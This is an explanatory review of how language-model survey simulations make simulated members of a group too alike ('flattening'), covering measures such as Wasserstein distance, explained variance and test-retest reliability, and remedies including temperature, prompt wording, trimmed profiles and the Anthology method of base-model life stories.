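# Restoring realistic variety within groups when language models simulate people: backstories, individual data, fine-tuning and ensembles

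## What flattening is and how it is measured

A survey simulation is a survey that a language model answers in place of people. A researcher gives the model a description of a person and a question from a real questionnaire, records the answer, and repeats this with hundreds or thousands of other descriptions. Market researchers, political scientists and product teams use these "silicon samples" to pretest questionnaires, estimate how a population might react to a message, and get a rough idea of opinion in groups that are expensive to reach.

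Flattening occurs when the simulated members of a group vary less than its real members. It can happen even when the totals look respectable. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) gives an example from a simulation of Korean citizens. Two real respondents of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of options 4 to 8 per cent of the time, while two simulated respondents with matching attributes did so 46 to 47 per cent of the time.

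### How a simulation produces its numbers

A simulated respondent is a language model prompted or trained to answer as one particular person, real or invented. The profile is the short list of attributes the model receives about this person. The persona is all the text describing the person the model should imitate, whether that is just a profile or a long life story.

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, print a typical prompt in full. The model must role-play a 47-year-old female consumer from Poland who lives in a town or small city, has 14 years of education, and is in paid work and "coping on present income". Another 21 lines cover what matters to her, from being rich to caring for nature. The prompt ends with the question (how worried are you about climate change?), five options from "Not at all worried" to "Extremely worried", and an instruction to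 return only the chosen option. Suchecki and Florès built 14,000 such respondents, each from the recorded attributes of one participant in the European Social Survey, and asked each of them 15 questions. They sent every question in a separate call so that no answer could influence the next.

The simplest way to collect an answer is to take whatever option the model returns. Open models also let researchers see how likely each option was. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) before it writes anything, so if the options are numbered, the researcher can read off the probability of each digit. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) did this with two open models and found that the option digits held more than 99 per cent of the probability on average. Many closed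 models do not expose these probabilities. Researchers can also ask the model to write out a percentage for each option. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared this method with the single-answer prompt and found that the written percentages came much closer to the real totals. However, the method does not produce simulated individuals whom researchers can ask follow-up questions.

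Adding up the answers gives a response distribution, which is the share of a group that chooses each option. Most of the research has focused on distributional alignment, which means making this distribution match the one pollsters measured in the real group.

The kind of model matters too. A base model is a language model trained only to continue text. An instruction-tuned model, such as a familiar chatbot, has had further training to follow requests and behave as a helpful assistant. In *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) argue that a base model retains the voices of the many millions of people who wrote its training text, which a simulation needs, and that instruction tuning pushes them all towards one helpful and largely unemotional voice.

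### Three faults that look alike

A simulation can get a group wrong in three ways, which the literature often runs together.

A simulation can get a group's average answer wrong. Suchecki and Florès call this a level shift and compute it as the simulated mean minus the human mean, divided by the standard deviation of the human answers. Both of their models, for instance, considerably overstated Europeans' interest in politics. A level shift can leave the differences between people intact, as it would if every simulated respondent's answer moved one step up the scale. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, use "misportrayal" for a related error in content, where answers resemble what outsiders imagine a group would say. When they prompted GPT-4 to speak about immigration as a person with impaired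 vision, its answer mentioned not being able to see images of crowds at the border.

Flattening is a fault of spread, and it can occur when the average is exactly right.

Suchecki and Florès use the term "over-determination" for simulations in which the variation in answers follows people's profiles too closely. A profile explains a modest part of the differences among real people's answers, but far more in an over-determined simulation, where knowing the profile is almost enough to predict the answer.

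Flattening and over-determination are easy to confuse because flattening can cause over-determination. Suppose that in an invented population of two parties, the variance of answers is 1.2 within each party and 0.3 between the parties. Party then explains 0.3 out of 1.5, or 20 per cent. If a model shrinks the variance within each party to 0.3 but leaves the parties where they are, party explains half, although the parties are no further apart. Suppose another model keeps the variance within each party at 1.2 but pushes the parties apart until the variance between them is also 1.2. Party again explains half, but this is caricature without flattening. Suchecki and Florès found something similar in answers on whether children should learn obedience. The simulated answers spread more widely than the human ones, and the extra spread followed the profile.

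The term "flatten" can be confusing because researchers use it in two senses. Wang and colleagues use it for the loss of differences within a group, which is the sense used here. Chen and colleagues use it for the loss of differences *between* groups, and report that models exaggerate those differences instead. The two findings are compatible because a simulation can exaggerate differences between groups while reducing differences within each group.

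Wang and colleagues point out that researchers rarely recruit a sample to hear one opinion; they want the range. In their study, the models often described non-binary life as the same struggle with people ignoring pronouns. The non-binary participants they quote described more varied experiences: one used both he/him and they/them, and another wrote of misconceptions about pronouns and about who "qualifies" as non-binary. According to Chen and colleagues, a marketing team that chose its target segment from simulated answers would often choose the wrong one, and would sometimes see a difference between segments that does not exist. Flattening also distorts the results of experiments, because researchers usually express the size of an effect as the difference between two conditions divided by the standard deviation of the answers. When the answers vary too little, the effect looks too large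 even if the raw difference is right. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, warn that a researcher who plans a study from such inflated effects will recruit too few people.

### Measures for a single question

Number the answer options from 1 to $K$. For the $n$ members of a group, with answers $x_i$ and mean $\bar{x}$, the **within-group standard deviation** is

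$$s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2}$$

and its square is the variance. Dividing the simulated value by the human one gives a direct reading of flattening: 1 is correct, anything lower is too uniform. It is a crude reading, though. A group split evenly between 2 and 4 has a variance of 1, and so does a group in which three quarters answer 3 and the rest divide evenly between 1 and 5.

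The **Wasserstein distance**, also known as the earth mover's distance, compares whole distributions. It is the least average distance that answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. If $F(k)$ is the share of real people who choose option $k$ or a lower one, and $G(k)$ is the same share among simulated respondents, then

$$W=\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\left|F(k)-G(k)\right|$$

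in steps of the scale. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, explain why they prefer it to checking whether the model's top choice matches the group's. If "somewhat likely" is the most common human answer, a model that favours "very likely" and a model that favours "very unlikely" both miss, and a check of the top choice scores them the same. The Wasserstein distance is larger for "very unlikely", as it should be. What the distance does not do is separate the faults, since a wrong average and a missing spread both raise it.

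For over-determination the basic quantity is the **share of variance explained by the profile**. With one attribute, such as party, it is

$$\eta^2=\frac{\text{variance between groups}}{\text{variance between groups}+\text{variance within groups}}$$

and runs from 0 (party reveals nothing about the answer) to 1 (party settles it). Chen and colleagues compute $\eta^2$ for the model and for real people and subtract; a positive difference, their "stereotyping index", means that the model leans too hard on the attribute. For a profile with many attributes, Suchecki and Florès fit a regression that predicts answers from all of them, test it on respondents left out of the fitting, and report the explained share as $R^2$.

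A share has the weakness that the invented parties exposed: it rises when the within-group variance falls, whatever happens between groups. Suchecki and Florès therefore add a second figure in human units:

$$\text{explained variance}=R^2\times\frac{\text{variance of simulated answers}}{\text{variance of human answers}}$$

In the invented population, this measure is 0.2 for real people, 0.2 for the model that only shrank the spread within each party, and 0.8 for the model that moved the parties further apart. The choice of measure also changes conclusions about real models. Of the two that Suchecki and Florès tested, GPT-5-mini had the higher $R^2$, but Gemini 2.5 Flash had the higher explained variance in human units, because GPT-5-mini compressed its answers more.

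### Measures across questions and repeated answers

Every figure so far looks at one question at a time. A simulation could match them all and still put together people who do not exist, with combinations of views that hardly anyone holds or, more commonly, with views that fit together too neatly. Bang and colleagues draw here on an old finding of political science, which goes back to Philip Converse in 1964: most citizens form their opinions issue by issue, and only the politically engaged hold consistent packages. The **correlation error** tests for this. Compute the correlation $r_{jk}$ between the answers to every pair of questions $j$ and $k$, once for real people and once for simulated respondents, and measure the distance between the two tables:

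$$\sqrt{\sum_{j,k}\left(r_{jk}^{\text{sim}}-r_{jk}^{\text{human}}\right)^2}$$

Bang and colleagues point out that random answering can lower the error between simulated and human correlations without making the simulated people more lifelike. Random answers pull every correlation towards zero, so if the simulated correlations start out too high, adding noise brings them down towards the human values.

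Closing the loophole takes a measure of whether the differences belong to persons. Imagine asking every respondent $r$ the same question many times over, with no memory of earlier answers. Each has an average answer $\mathbb{E}[x_r]$ and some scatter around it, $\operatorname{Var}(x_r)$. The total variance then splits exactly in two:

$$\operatorname{Var}(x)=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_r\!\left(\mathbb{E}[x_r]\right)}_{\text{between persons}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_r\!\left[\operatorname{Var}(x_r)\right]}_{\text{within a person}}$$

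**Test-retest reliability** is the between-person variance divided by the total variance. It equals the correlation between a first and a second round of answers, because two answers from the same person share only that person's average, so their covariance is the between-person variance. When a model's answer probabilities are available, Bang and colleagues compute reliability directly from them, without asking twice.

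Real people are not perfectly reliable. Classical test theory, the standard account in psychology, treats any observed answer as a true score plus an error, and people also change their minds. A simulated respondent should therefore match the human reliability figure rather than reach 1, and Bang and colleagues penalize deviations in either direction when they tune their method. They take the human figure from panels that answered the same questions twice, ten days apart in one case. This figure slightly understates how reliable human answers are, because some people changed their opinion between the two surveys.

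Reliability can be high even when a simulation has no variety within groups, because the variance between persons includes differences between groups. If every simulated Democrat gives one fixed answer and every simulated Republican gives another, reliability is perfect even though the members of each party are identical. Reliability figures should therefore be read alongside the spread within each group.

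When each simulated respondent copies a known person, a more direct test is how often the simulation gives that person's actual answer. **Normalized accuracy** divides this hit rate by the rate at which people reproduce their own earlier answers. Park and colleagues had 1,052 Americans repeat a questionnaire after two weeks. Participants gave the same answers to the General Social Survey items 79.5 per cent of the time, so a simulation with 79.5 per cent accuracy would score 1. A simulation can score 0.75 without any differences between individuals, because giving everybody the sample's most common answer to each question was right 59.3 per cent of the time. Park and colleagues caution that good predictions for individuals do not guarantee a faithful simulated population.

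Even a perfect simulator would show some error on these measures, because two random samples from the same population never agree exactly. The error between two such samples is the **human floor**. Suh and colleagues estimate it by repeatedly drawing respondents from the original survey and comparing them with the full group, while Bang and colleagues compare one half of their respondents with the other. Suh and colleagues also set a ceiling, the error of a guess that gives every option the same probability. On one standard set of opinion questions, their floor was a Wasserstein distance of 0.031 and their ceiling was 0.178. A simulator's error means little until one knows where it lies between a floor and ceiling like these.

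### Two ways to fail on a five-point question

Suppose that on a five-point item, 10 per cent of a group choose 1, 20 per cent choose 2, 40 per cent choose 3, 20 per cent choose 4 and 10 per cent choose 5. The mean is 3. Answers of 1 and 5 are two points from the mean and answers of 2 and 4 are one point from it, so the variance is $0.2\times4+0.4\times1=1.2$. Assume that 0.9 of this 1.2 is variance between people and the other 0.3 is variance within them. The reliability is then $0.9/1.2=0.75$.

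Simulation A gives the answer 3 for every member of the group. Simulation B draws each member's answer separately and at random from the group's actual distribution.

| | Real group | Simulation A | Simulation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Variance | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Wasserstein distance from the real group | – | 0.8 | 0 |
| Chance of matching a given member's answer | – | 40% | 26% |
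| Reliability | 0.75 | undefined | 0 |

Simulation A shows complete flattening. To match the real answers, a fifth of its answers must move two steps and two fifths must move one, so the distance is 0.8. Its respondents never contradict themselves, but they all give the same answers, so there is no variance to divide up.

Simulation B would pass any test that checks only the overall distribution of responses, which it matches perfectly. Yet all of its variance of 1.2 is within a person. Someone who answers 5 today is no more likely than anyone else to answer 5 tomorrow, or to hold the views on other subjects that tend to go with a 5. A researcher could not follow one of these respondents through a panel, or compare those who changed their minds with those who did not, because the simulation has no persistent individuals. Bang and colleagues tested a similar baseline that uses no language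 model and draws each answer from the distribution of the respondent's party. Its reliability was 0.13 of the human level. Even that comes from differences between the parties, since within a party the baseline draws answers in the same way as Simulation B.

The simulation with no variety scores highest in the accuracy row. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, prove that this holds in general. Let $p_i$ be the share of people who hold opinion $i$, with $p_1$ the largest, and let $q_i$ be the probability that the model gives opinion $i$. The expected hit rate is $\sum p_i q_i$, which can never exceed $p_1\sum q_i=p_1$, and the model reaches that limit by always giving the most common opinion. Li, Li and Qiu suggest that flattening comes from training that rewards this kind of accuracy. Wang and colleagues offer a similar explanation but attribute flattening to cross-entropy,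 the loss function of ordinary language-model training. Their argument is weaker because cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the real frequencies, 10/20/40/20/10 in this case, and Suh and colleagues use a closely related loss to teach models whole distributions. Always giving the most common answer helps only when the score counts hits. That would fit the view of Moon and colleagues that the later tuning causes flattening, although Suchecki and Florès note that the existing evidence does not establish it as the cause in the models they tested.

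A remedy for flattening must restore the spread that Simulation A lacks, and the restored differences between simulated people must persist when the same people answer again and when they answer other questions. The following sections judge each remedy on both requirements. The easiest way to meet one is often to fail the other. Adding noise to Simulation A, for example, increases its spread but gradually turns it into Simulation B.

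## Why new wording, more randomness and repeated sampling fall short

The simplest remedies for flattening change only how the researcher asks. The researcher can reword the prompt, make the model's output more random, ask the same question several times, or trim the profile so that the model has less to follow. None of this requires new data about people or any training, so a remedy that does must work clearly better to justify the extra effort. How much the simple remedies can help depends on what simulated answers lack, which the European simulation by Suchecki and Florès measures in the most detail.

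### What the simulated answers lack

Suchecki and Florès drew their 14,000 participants at random, 500 from each of 28 countries. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini received 31 facts about each participant: the country, nine circumstances such as age, schooling, income and health, and 21 answers about personal values. The topics of the 15 questions included trust, immigration, religion and life satisfaction. Suchecki and Florès did not let a model write or embellish the descriptions, because model-written text would have added its own coherence.

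They fitted their regression of answers on profiles once to the human answers and once to each model's. The people and the predictors are identical, so if the profile predicts one set of answers better than another, the reason lies in how the answers came about and not in who was in the sample. With the variance of the human answers set to 1, the averages over the 15 questions are:

| | Variance the profile explains | Variance it leaves unexplained | Total |
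|---|---|---|---|
| Real participants | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 |

The table shows both over-determination and flattening. Profiles account for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the simulated answers as in the human ones, so simulated people with different profiles differ too much. Simulated people who share a profile are too similar, because Gemini keeps only about a third of the human variation that profiles don't account for, and GPT-5-mini keeps less than a fifth.

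The mixture varies by question. On the obedience question, the profile-driven variance alone was about 1.22 in both models. On interest in politics, the problem is almost entirely flattening. GPT-5-mini answered "Quite interested" for 89 per cent of its respondents, compared with 33 per cent of the real participants, and hardly ever answered "Not at all interested", which a fifth of the participants chose.

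Noise in survey answers is unlikely to fully explain why people look unpredictable. Suchecki and Florès had no repeat interviews to measure this noise, so they asked how much of it would be needed to close the gap. For the typical question, the reliability of the human answers would have to be as low as 0.22, meaning more than three quarters of the variation between people would be noise, which is hard to believe of a major survey.

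Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with different models and much shorter profiles. They tested two Claude models and two Llama models on the US General Social Survey and on 63 countries in the World Values Survey. One US question is whether it is better for everyone if the man achieves outside the home and the woman looks after the family. Political views explain about 10 per cent of the variation in real answers to it, but 60 to 69 per cent in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, political views explain about 1.5 per cent of the variation in real answers and up to about 67 per cent in the models' answers.

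Models can exaggerate the gaps between groups and also make each group too uniform, and a simple calculation suggests that they do both here. For the share of variance explained by political group to rise from 10 per cent to between 60 and 69, the variance between groups has to grow 13 to 20 times relative to the variance within them. Chen and colleagues also found that, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the median gap between groups on the American questions was 2.3 times the real one. A gap of that size would raise the variance between groups about fivefold. To account for the rest, the variance within groups would have to shrink to between a quarter and two fifths of its real size. This is only a rough illustration, because the median also covers other questions and attributes.

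A better model is no cure. Sonnet 4.6 leaned on demographic attributes more heavily than the smaller Haiku 4.5 did in both surveys.

### The typical answer and the actual person

Each simulated respondent in the European study is based on a real participant, so Suchecki and Florès could compare the simulated answers with both that person's answers and the typical answer for the profile. They estimated the typical answer with the human regression, leaving out the person in question. Gemini's answers correlated 0.59 with the typical answer and GPT-5-mini's 0.55, while the real participants' own answers correlated only 0.44 with it. Gemini's answers correlated 0.28 with those of the actual person, and GPT-5-mini's 0.26.

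So the models follow the general tendency of a profile more closely than the people with that profile do, and their answers reveal little about any one person. The regression, which used only the same 31 facts and other people's answers, predicted the actual person at 0.44. Chen and colleagues similarly compared four models with a simple lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On the World Values Survey, the table was right 39 per cent of the time, while the models, asked for a single answer, were right 17 to 25 per cent of the time.

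The answers that models give as typical for a profile only partly match those typical of real people with that profile. The models get many averages wrong, and before Suchecki and Florès corrected for this, Gemini's answers were slightly farther from the typical human answer than the human answers themselves were.

The variation in the models' answers also depends on different facts about a person than the variation in people's answers does. The best predictor of people feeling personally responsible for climate change was the country they lived in, whereas the best predictor of GPT-5-mini's answers was the profile's line about caring for nature. That line accounted for 62 per cent of the variation that the profile explained in the model's answers, compared with 25 per cent in people's. Both models tended to give most weight to whichever value sounded closest to the question.

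If the same few values shape the answers to many questions, those answers will move together. Suchecki and Florès measured this with the participation ratio, computed from the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of the table of correlations among the 15 questions:

$$PR=\frac{\left(\sum_k\lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k\lambda_k^2}$$

This measure would be 15 if the questions were unrelated and 1 if every answer followed from a single underlying attitude. Real participants scored 9.67, Gemini 5.03 and GPT-5-mini 5.31. Two questions typically correlate at about 0.20 in people and 0.37 in the models. Some of this gap comes from noise in people's answers, which weakens correlations. Correcting for that noise, assuming a reliability of 0.7, would lower the human score to about 7, still well above the models' scores. The models' extra consistency can't come from remembering earlier answers, because each question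 was sent in a separate call.

### Asking the same respondent again

A language model's different answers to the same prompt do not necessarily represent different people with the same profile. Suchecki and Florès tested this by asking 1,000 of the GPT-5-mini respondents every question three times. Two answers from the same respondent to the same question were identical 70.5 per cent of the time, and average reliability was 0.825.

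Variation between repeated calls was 0.098 in the units of the table above, about 12 per cent of the human variation that the profile does not explain (0.808). This share ranged from 4.5 per cent for life satisfaction to 31.5 per cent for loyalty towards leaders.

Even this 12 per cent is the wrong kind of variation, the kind that Simulation B had. If human answers have a reliability of 0.7, then about 0.3 of the human variance is noise and about 0.5 is lasting differences between people who share a profile. GPT-5-mini has roughly a third of that noise and at most a tenth of those lasting differences, since subtracting its noise of 0.098 from its unexplained variance of 0.147 leaves 0.049. Suchecki and Florès warn against reading even that remainder as individuality, because it may contain patterns that their regression missed and because the 0.147 and the 0.098 come from different samples.

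Averaging over many calls reduces variety further, because it removes the noise and leaves a steadier estimate of the one answer the model associates with the profile.

### Telling the model less

If models follow the profile too closely, shortening it might reduce its influence. Suchecki and Florès tried this on 1,000 GPT-5-mini respondents. For each question, they withheld the three attributes that had contributed most to the model's answers. For life satisfaction, these were the household's income situation, health and main activity. In one version they deleted the three lines, and in another they kept the labels but replaced the values with "Not Recorded", in case the length of the prompt mattered. The two versions gave nearly the same results.

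Deleting the lines cut the variance explained by the profile from 0.427 to 0.230, while the unexplained variance hardly changed, from 0.186 to 0.198. Much of the exaggerated difference between profiles disappeared and almost no other variation replaced it, so the answers became more alike overall. On average, the most common answer to a question rose from 45 to 55 per cent of all answers. A person who knows less about somebody would normally guess less confidently, but GPT-5-mini gave a standard answer more often.

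Withholding the three attributes also shifted weight to the other 28, which explained a quarter more variance than they had when the model was given the full profile. This made up for only 14 to 19 per cent of what the missing three had contributed. In an earlier run that withheld only the strongest attribute, the second strongest became the most influential on 13 of the 15 questions. The effect also varied by question. Profile-driven variance fell by about nine tenths in answers about life satisfaction, but it grew in answers about admitting immigrants of a different ethnic group, because the model now relied on how much the person liked trying new things.

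Adding attributes doesn't clearly solve the problem either, because each new fact gives the model one more thing to base its answer on. Suchecki and Florès note that even digital twins given up to 500 of a person's earlier answers remained more predictable than the person.

### Changing the wording

Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options and, separately, rewrote the bulleted profile as a sentence. Neither change should matter. On the American questions, reversing the options changed 9.8 per cent of Sonnet's answers and 10.8 per cent of Haiku's, and rewriting the profile changed about 9 per cent. Running the same prompt twice changed only 1.1 per cent of Sonnet's answers and 2.6 per cent of Haiku's. On the World Values Survey, reversing the options changed 14 per cent of Sonnet's answers and 23 per cent of Haiku's.

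A researcher could exploit this by giving simulated respondents different wordings, which would probably spread out the pooled answers somewhat. But the spread would come from the layout of the prompt. If each respondent kept one wording throughout, the same differences might even appear when the question was asked again, but they would still be unrelated to anything about the person.

Asking for percentages instead of a single answer improves the totals but does not make the variation within groups more realistic. For Sonnet on the American questions, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.082 to 0.017. But the median excess influence of demographic attributes rose from 0.081 to 0.104. Small models also handle the format poorly. On the World Values Survey, 85 per cent of the percentage answers from the smallest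 Llama were unusable.

### Raising the temperature

Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. If a model gives option $i$ the probability $p_i$ at the normal setting of 1, then at temperature $T$ the probability becomes

$$q_i=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose three options have probabilities of 90, 8 and 2 per cent. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.4 changes these to about 80, 14 and 5 per cent. The answers spread out, but only because each respondent's answer changes more often from one call to the next, so all the extra variance is within respondents. Higher temperatures also pull every respondent's probabilities towards the same even split, which shrinks the differences between respondents.

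Wang and colleagues tested the randomness setting on written answers, where it has a further drawback. They ran their experiments in July and August 2023 with GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-2-Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, so the exact results are out of date. They collected 100 simulated answers per question for each of 16 American demographic groups, covering race, gender, age and disability, and compared them with what members of those groups wrote. The simulated answers were less varied on nearly every measure in all four models.

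They then raised GPT-4's temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 and 1.4 for Black and White men and women. Its answers matched the human ones in the share of unusual words and word pairs only at 1.4, and only because the model had begun to write nonsense. On the three measures of meaning or expressed opinion, GPT-4 remained less varied than people at every setting. The test is weak evidence about multiple-choice answers, because a single token cannot turn into gibberish. Bang and colleagues later made a fairer comparison for that case, testing temperature and instructions to be diverse against other methods at equal reliability.

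Lee and Jeon (2025), in *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, studied a narrower problem, homogeneity bias, in which a model portrays some groups as more alike than others. They had six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, write 30-word stories about Black and White men and women from 200 templates. Stories about Black people were more alike than stories about White people in five of the six models, and stories about women were more alike than stories about men in five of the six.

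Perhaps the models were simply more certain of each next word when they wrote about these groups. Lee and Jeon checked by computing the entropy of the model's choice at each position:

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{20}p_i\log_2 p_i$$

where the sum runs over the 20 likeliest tokens. The entropy is near zero when one token is almost certain and rises as the probabilities even out. None of the six models showed a difference in entropy between men and women. Differences by race held up on both of their measures of uncertainty in only two models, and in one of those the entropy was higher for Black characters. Lee and Jeon conclude that the bias arises elsewhere, probably in the training data or in how models represent groups, and that this is why an earlier experiment by Lee with GPT-4's temperature had failed to remove it.

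This conclusion is limited because the study compares groups with one another and uses short stories rather than survey answers. It leaves open whether entropy is too low for all groups alike, in which case more randomness could still widen the spread. But it makes it unlikely that increasing randomness alone would give the most stereotyped groups the extra variety they lack.

Users cannot set the temperature in the GPT-5 series of reasoning models, so they cannot raise it to get more varied answers.

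### Names, star signs and invented strangers

Wang and colleagues tried two other substitutes for the bare group label, the first of which was a name. People rarely state their race in what they write, but their names often appear beside it. A name such as Darnell Pierre might therefore lead a model to draw on text *by* Black men, rather than the text *about* them that the label "Black man" evokes. On questions about politics and about life in America, names generally brought the answers for Black men and women closer to what Black participants wrote, but a gap remained, and Llama-2's answers for Black men did not get closer. The improvement was smaller for White men and women. Names can improve the content of the answers, but a name does not in itself create differences among the people who might bear it. Names also don't help with groups they do not reveal, such as people with impaired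 vision, whom the models portrayed especially badly.

They also replaced demographic labels with Myers-Briggs personality types, political leanings, star signs and crowd workers' short descriptions of invented strangers. The aim was only to collect a wide range of ideas, such as the harms of an app for renting other people's personalities. The descriptions of strangers produced the widest range in three of the four models; in the fourth, star signs and personality types did well. A researcher who wants ideas can therefore avoid demographic labels, which led GPT-4 to begin with "Hey girl!" when simulating a Black woman and "Hey buddy" when simulating a White man.

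The result is much weaker for simulating a population, because Wang and colleagues compared the range of answers only with the range from other prompts, not with the range among people. One of their measures also rose partly because the answers repeated details from the descriptions. Star signs can make answers differ, but that is no reason to expect them to differ as real people's answers do, or in the right proportions.

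### Does assistant training narrow the answers?

All the models in these tests had been through assistant training, which Moon and colleagues blame for the loss of varied voices. If they are right, prompting may not be able to restore that variety. Suchecki and Florès cite several studies consistent with this explanation. Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer, makes its output less diverse than training on example answers alone. Jang and colleagues (2026) found that instruction-tuned models always gave the same answer for a given persona on more than half the questions in an opinion benchmark.

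The results of Wang and colleagues only partly fit this explanation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied especially little and tended to cover just three of the five possible positions in 100 answers, which Wang and colleagues attribute to such training. But Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, whose makers had removed moralizing answers from its training data, also gave less varied answers than people. Because it was still a chat model, its results leave open whether such training reduces variety.

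The most direct test compares base models with the same models after their later training. According to Suchecki and Florès, Grief-Albert and colleagues (2026) did this with an American opinion panel and found that the base models matched the human response distributions more closely and better preserved differences between demographic groups. A closer match does not show that a base model will answer as the same person across questions.

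## Life stories written by a base model: the Anthology method

Moon and colleagues developed Anthology to make a base model answer a survey as one particular person. A base model first writes thousands of first-person life stories. The researchers then estimate what sort of person is telling each one and pair the stories with real survey participants. Finally, a base model reads a story and answers the questionnaire as its narrator. The idea is that a life story contains more information about a person than a profile does, including details no researcher would think to list, so two narrators of the same age, sex and education should give different answers.

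### Writing the stories

The stories come from davinci-002, a base model from OpenAI. The prompt begins "Tell me about yourself. How old are you? Where did you grow up?", goes on to ask what shaped the person and what they enjoy, and ends with the word "Answer:". Moon and colleagues kept the wording simple because academic language tends to produce more highly educated narrators. They set the temperature to 1 and collected about 10,000 stories.

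One narrator, in their 60s, remembers breakfasts of Kool-Aid mixed with powdered milk and a mother who could not resist roses at 29 cents a stem on the day before payday. A profile could also give the narrator's age and poor childhood, but the story suggests a temperament and an attitude to money as well.

Real autobiographies would serve the same purpose, but Moon and colleagues found too few public ones to simulate a large survey. Interviewing people to collect their life stories is expensive, and sharing the transcripts raises privacy problems. Invented stories avoid both difficulties, but the details a model invents can introduce bias.

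Moon and colleagues also tried the reverse order, giving a model a real respondent's profile and asking for a story to fit it. Base models sometimes wrote stories that contradicted the profile, so they used an instruction-tuned version of Mixtral instead. Their printed example describes a retired academic who enjoys his grandchildren, hiking and photography and is "grateful for [his] blessings".

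### Matching stories to respondents

To simulate a particular survey, researchers need stories whose narrators resemble its participants, but stories often leave out the narrator's income or race. Moon and colleagues therefore give each narrator a short demographic survey. They first use GPT-4o to find explicit statements of age, income and education in the story. For everything else, they prompt Llama 3 with the story and generate 40 answers to each demographic question. If 30 of the 40 answers are "female", they assign the narrator a 0.75 probability of being a woman.

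The fit between a real respondent $h_i$ and a story $v_j$ is the product of the probabilities that the narrator has each of the respondent's $k$ traits:

$$w(h_i,v_j)=\prod_{l=1}^{k}P(d_{jl}=t_{il})$$

Here $t_{il}$ is the respondent's value for trait $l$ (for example, "65 or older"), and $d_{jl}$ is the narrator's uncertain value for the same trait. Suppose there are three stories and two respondents, a woman and a man who are both over 65:

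| | Story A | Story B | Story C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the narrator is over 65 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Probability that the narrator is a woman | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Fit with the woman over 65 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Fit with the man over 65 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Greedy matching gives each respondent the best-fitting story, even if somebody else already has it, so the man and the woman both get story A. One-to-one matching uses each story at most once and maximizes the sum of the fits. It gives story A to the man and story B to the woman, for a total of 0.63. If she got story A instead, he would get story C, and the total would be 0.59.

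The drawback of greedy matching is that two simulated respondents share one life story. One-to-one matching avoids this but gives the woman a story whose narrator is probably under 65. Because Moon and colleagues append the real respondent's profile to the story, the prompt would describe a younger person's life and then state that she is over 65.

The formula also treats the traits as independent. If a story is equally likely to belong to a young woman or an old man, it gets the same score for a young man as for either of them, though it may not fit a young man at all.

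The model answers the survey questions one at a time. Each prompt contains the story, the profile, all earlier questions with the model's answers, and an instruction to keep those answers in mind. Moon and colleagues randomly reverse the order of the answer options, as the original pollsters did.

### Results on three Pew surveys

The test used three surveys from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, a representative panel of US adults. The surveys covered food and biomedical issues, political attitudes, and artificial intelligence and human enhancement. Moon and colleagues took six to eight questions from each and simulated about 2,500 respondents per survey. For comparison, they used two profile prompts. One was a short biography built from the respondent's attributes, and the other was a list of demographic questions with the respondent's answers. The table gives the average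 Wasserstein distance between the simulated and human answers, using greedy matching for the stories.

| | Food and biomedicine | Politics | AI and enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, better of the two profile prompts | 0.238 | 0.348 | 0.296 |
| Llama-3-70B, stories | 0.227 | 0.313 | 0.288 |
| Reduction | 5% | 10% | 3% |
| Mixtral-8x22B, biography prompt | 0.260 | 0.359 | 0.237 |
| Mixtral-8x22B, stories | 0.247 | 0.392 | 0.320 |
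| Human floor | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.081 |

With Llama, the stories helped a little in all three surveys, removing 6, 14 and 4 per cent of the error above the human floor. With Mixtral, the plain biography did better than the stories in two of the three surveys.

These gains are much smaller than the improvements reported in the paper's abstract, of up to 18 per cent in matching human responses and 27 per cent in consistency. According to the section on matching, those figures compare greedy matching with random matching, in which each respondent's profile follows a randomly chosen story. For Llama on the food survey, greedy matching gave a distance of 0.227, which is 16 per cent below the 0.270 for random matching, and a correlation error of 1.070, which is 21 per cent below the 1.362 for random matching. With Mixtral, random matching had the lower correlation error.

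Both profile prompts beat random stories on Llama, which shows that a badly matched story is worse than none. Much of the benefit of careful matching comes from avoiding this harm.

Correlation error improved about as little as the totals did. With Llama and greedy matching, it was 1.070, 0.973 and 0.765 in the three surveys, compared with 1.107, 1.032 and 0.767 for the better profile prompt. The human floors were between 0.327 and 0.418.

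A method can also match the totals best and the correlations worst. In the AI survey, the stories that Mixtral wrote to fit a profile produced the lowest Wasserstein distance of any method (0.215) but the highest correlation error (1.422). A researcher who checked only the totals would have chosen the method whose simulated people combined opinions least realistically.

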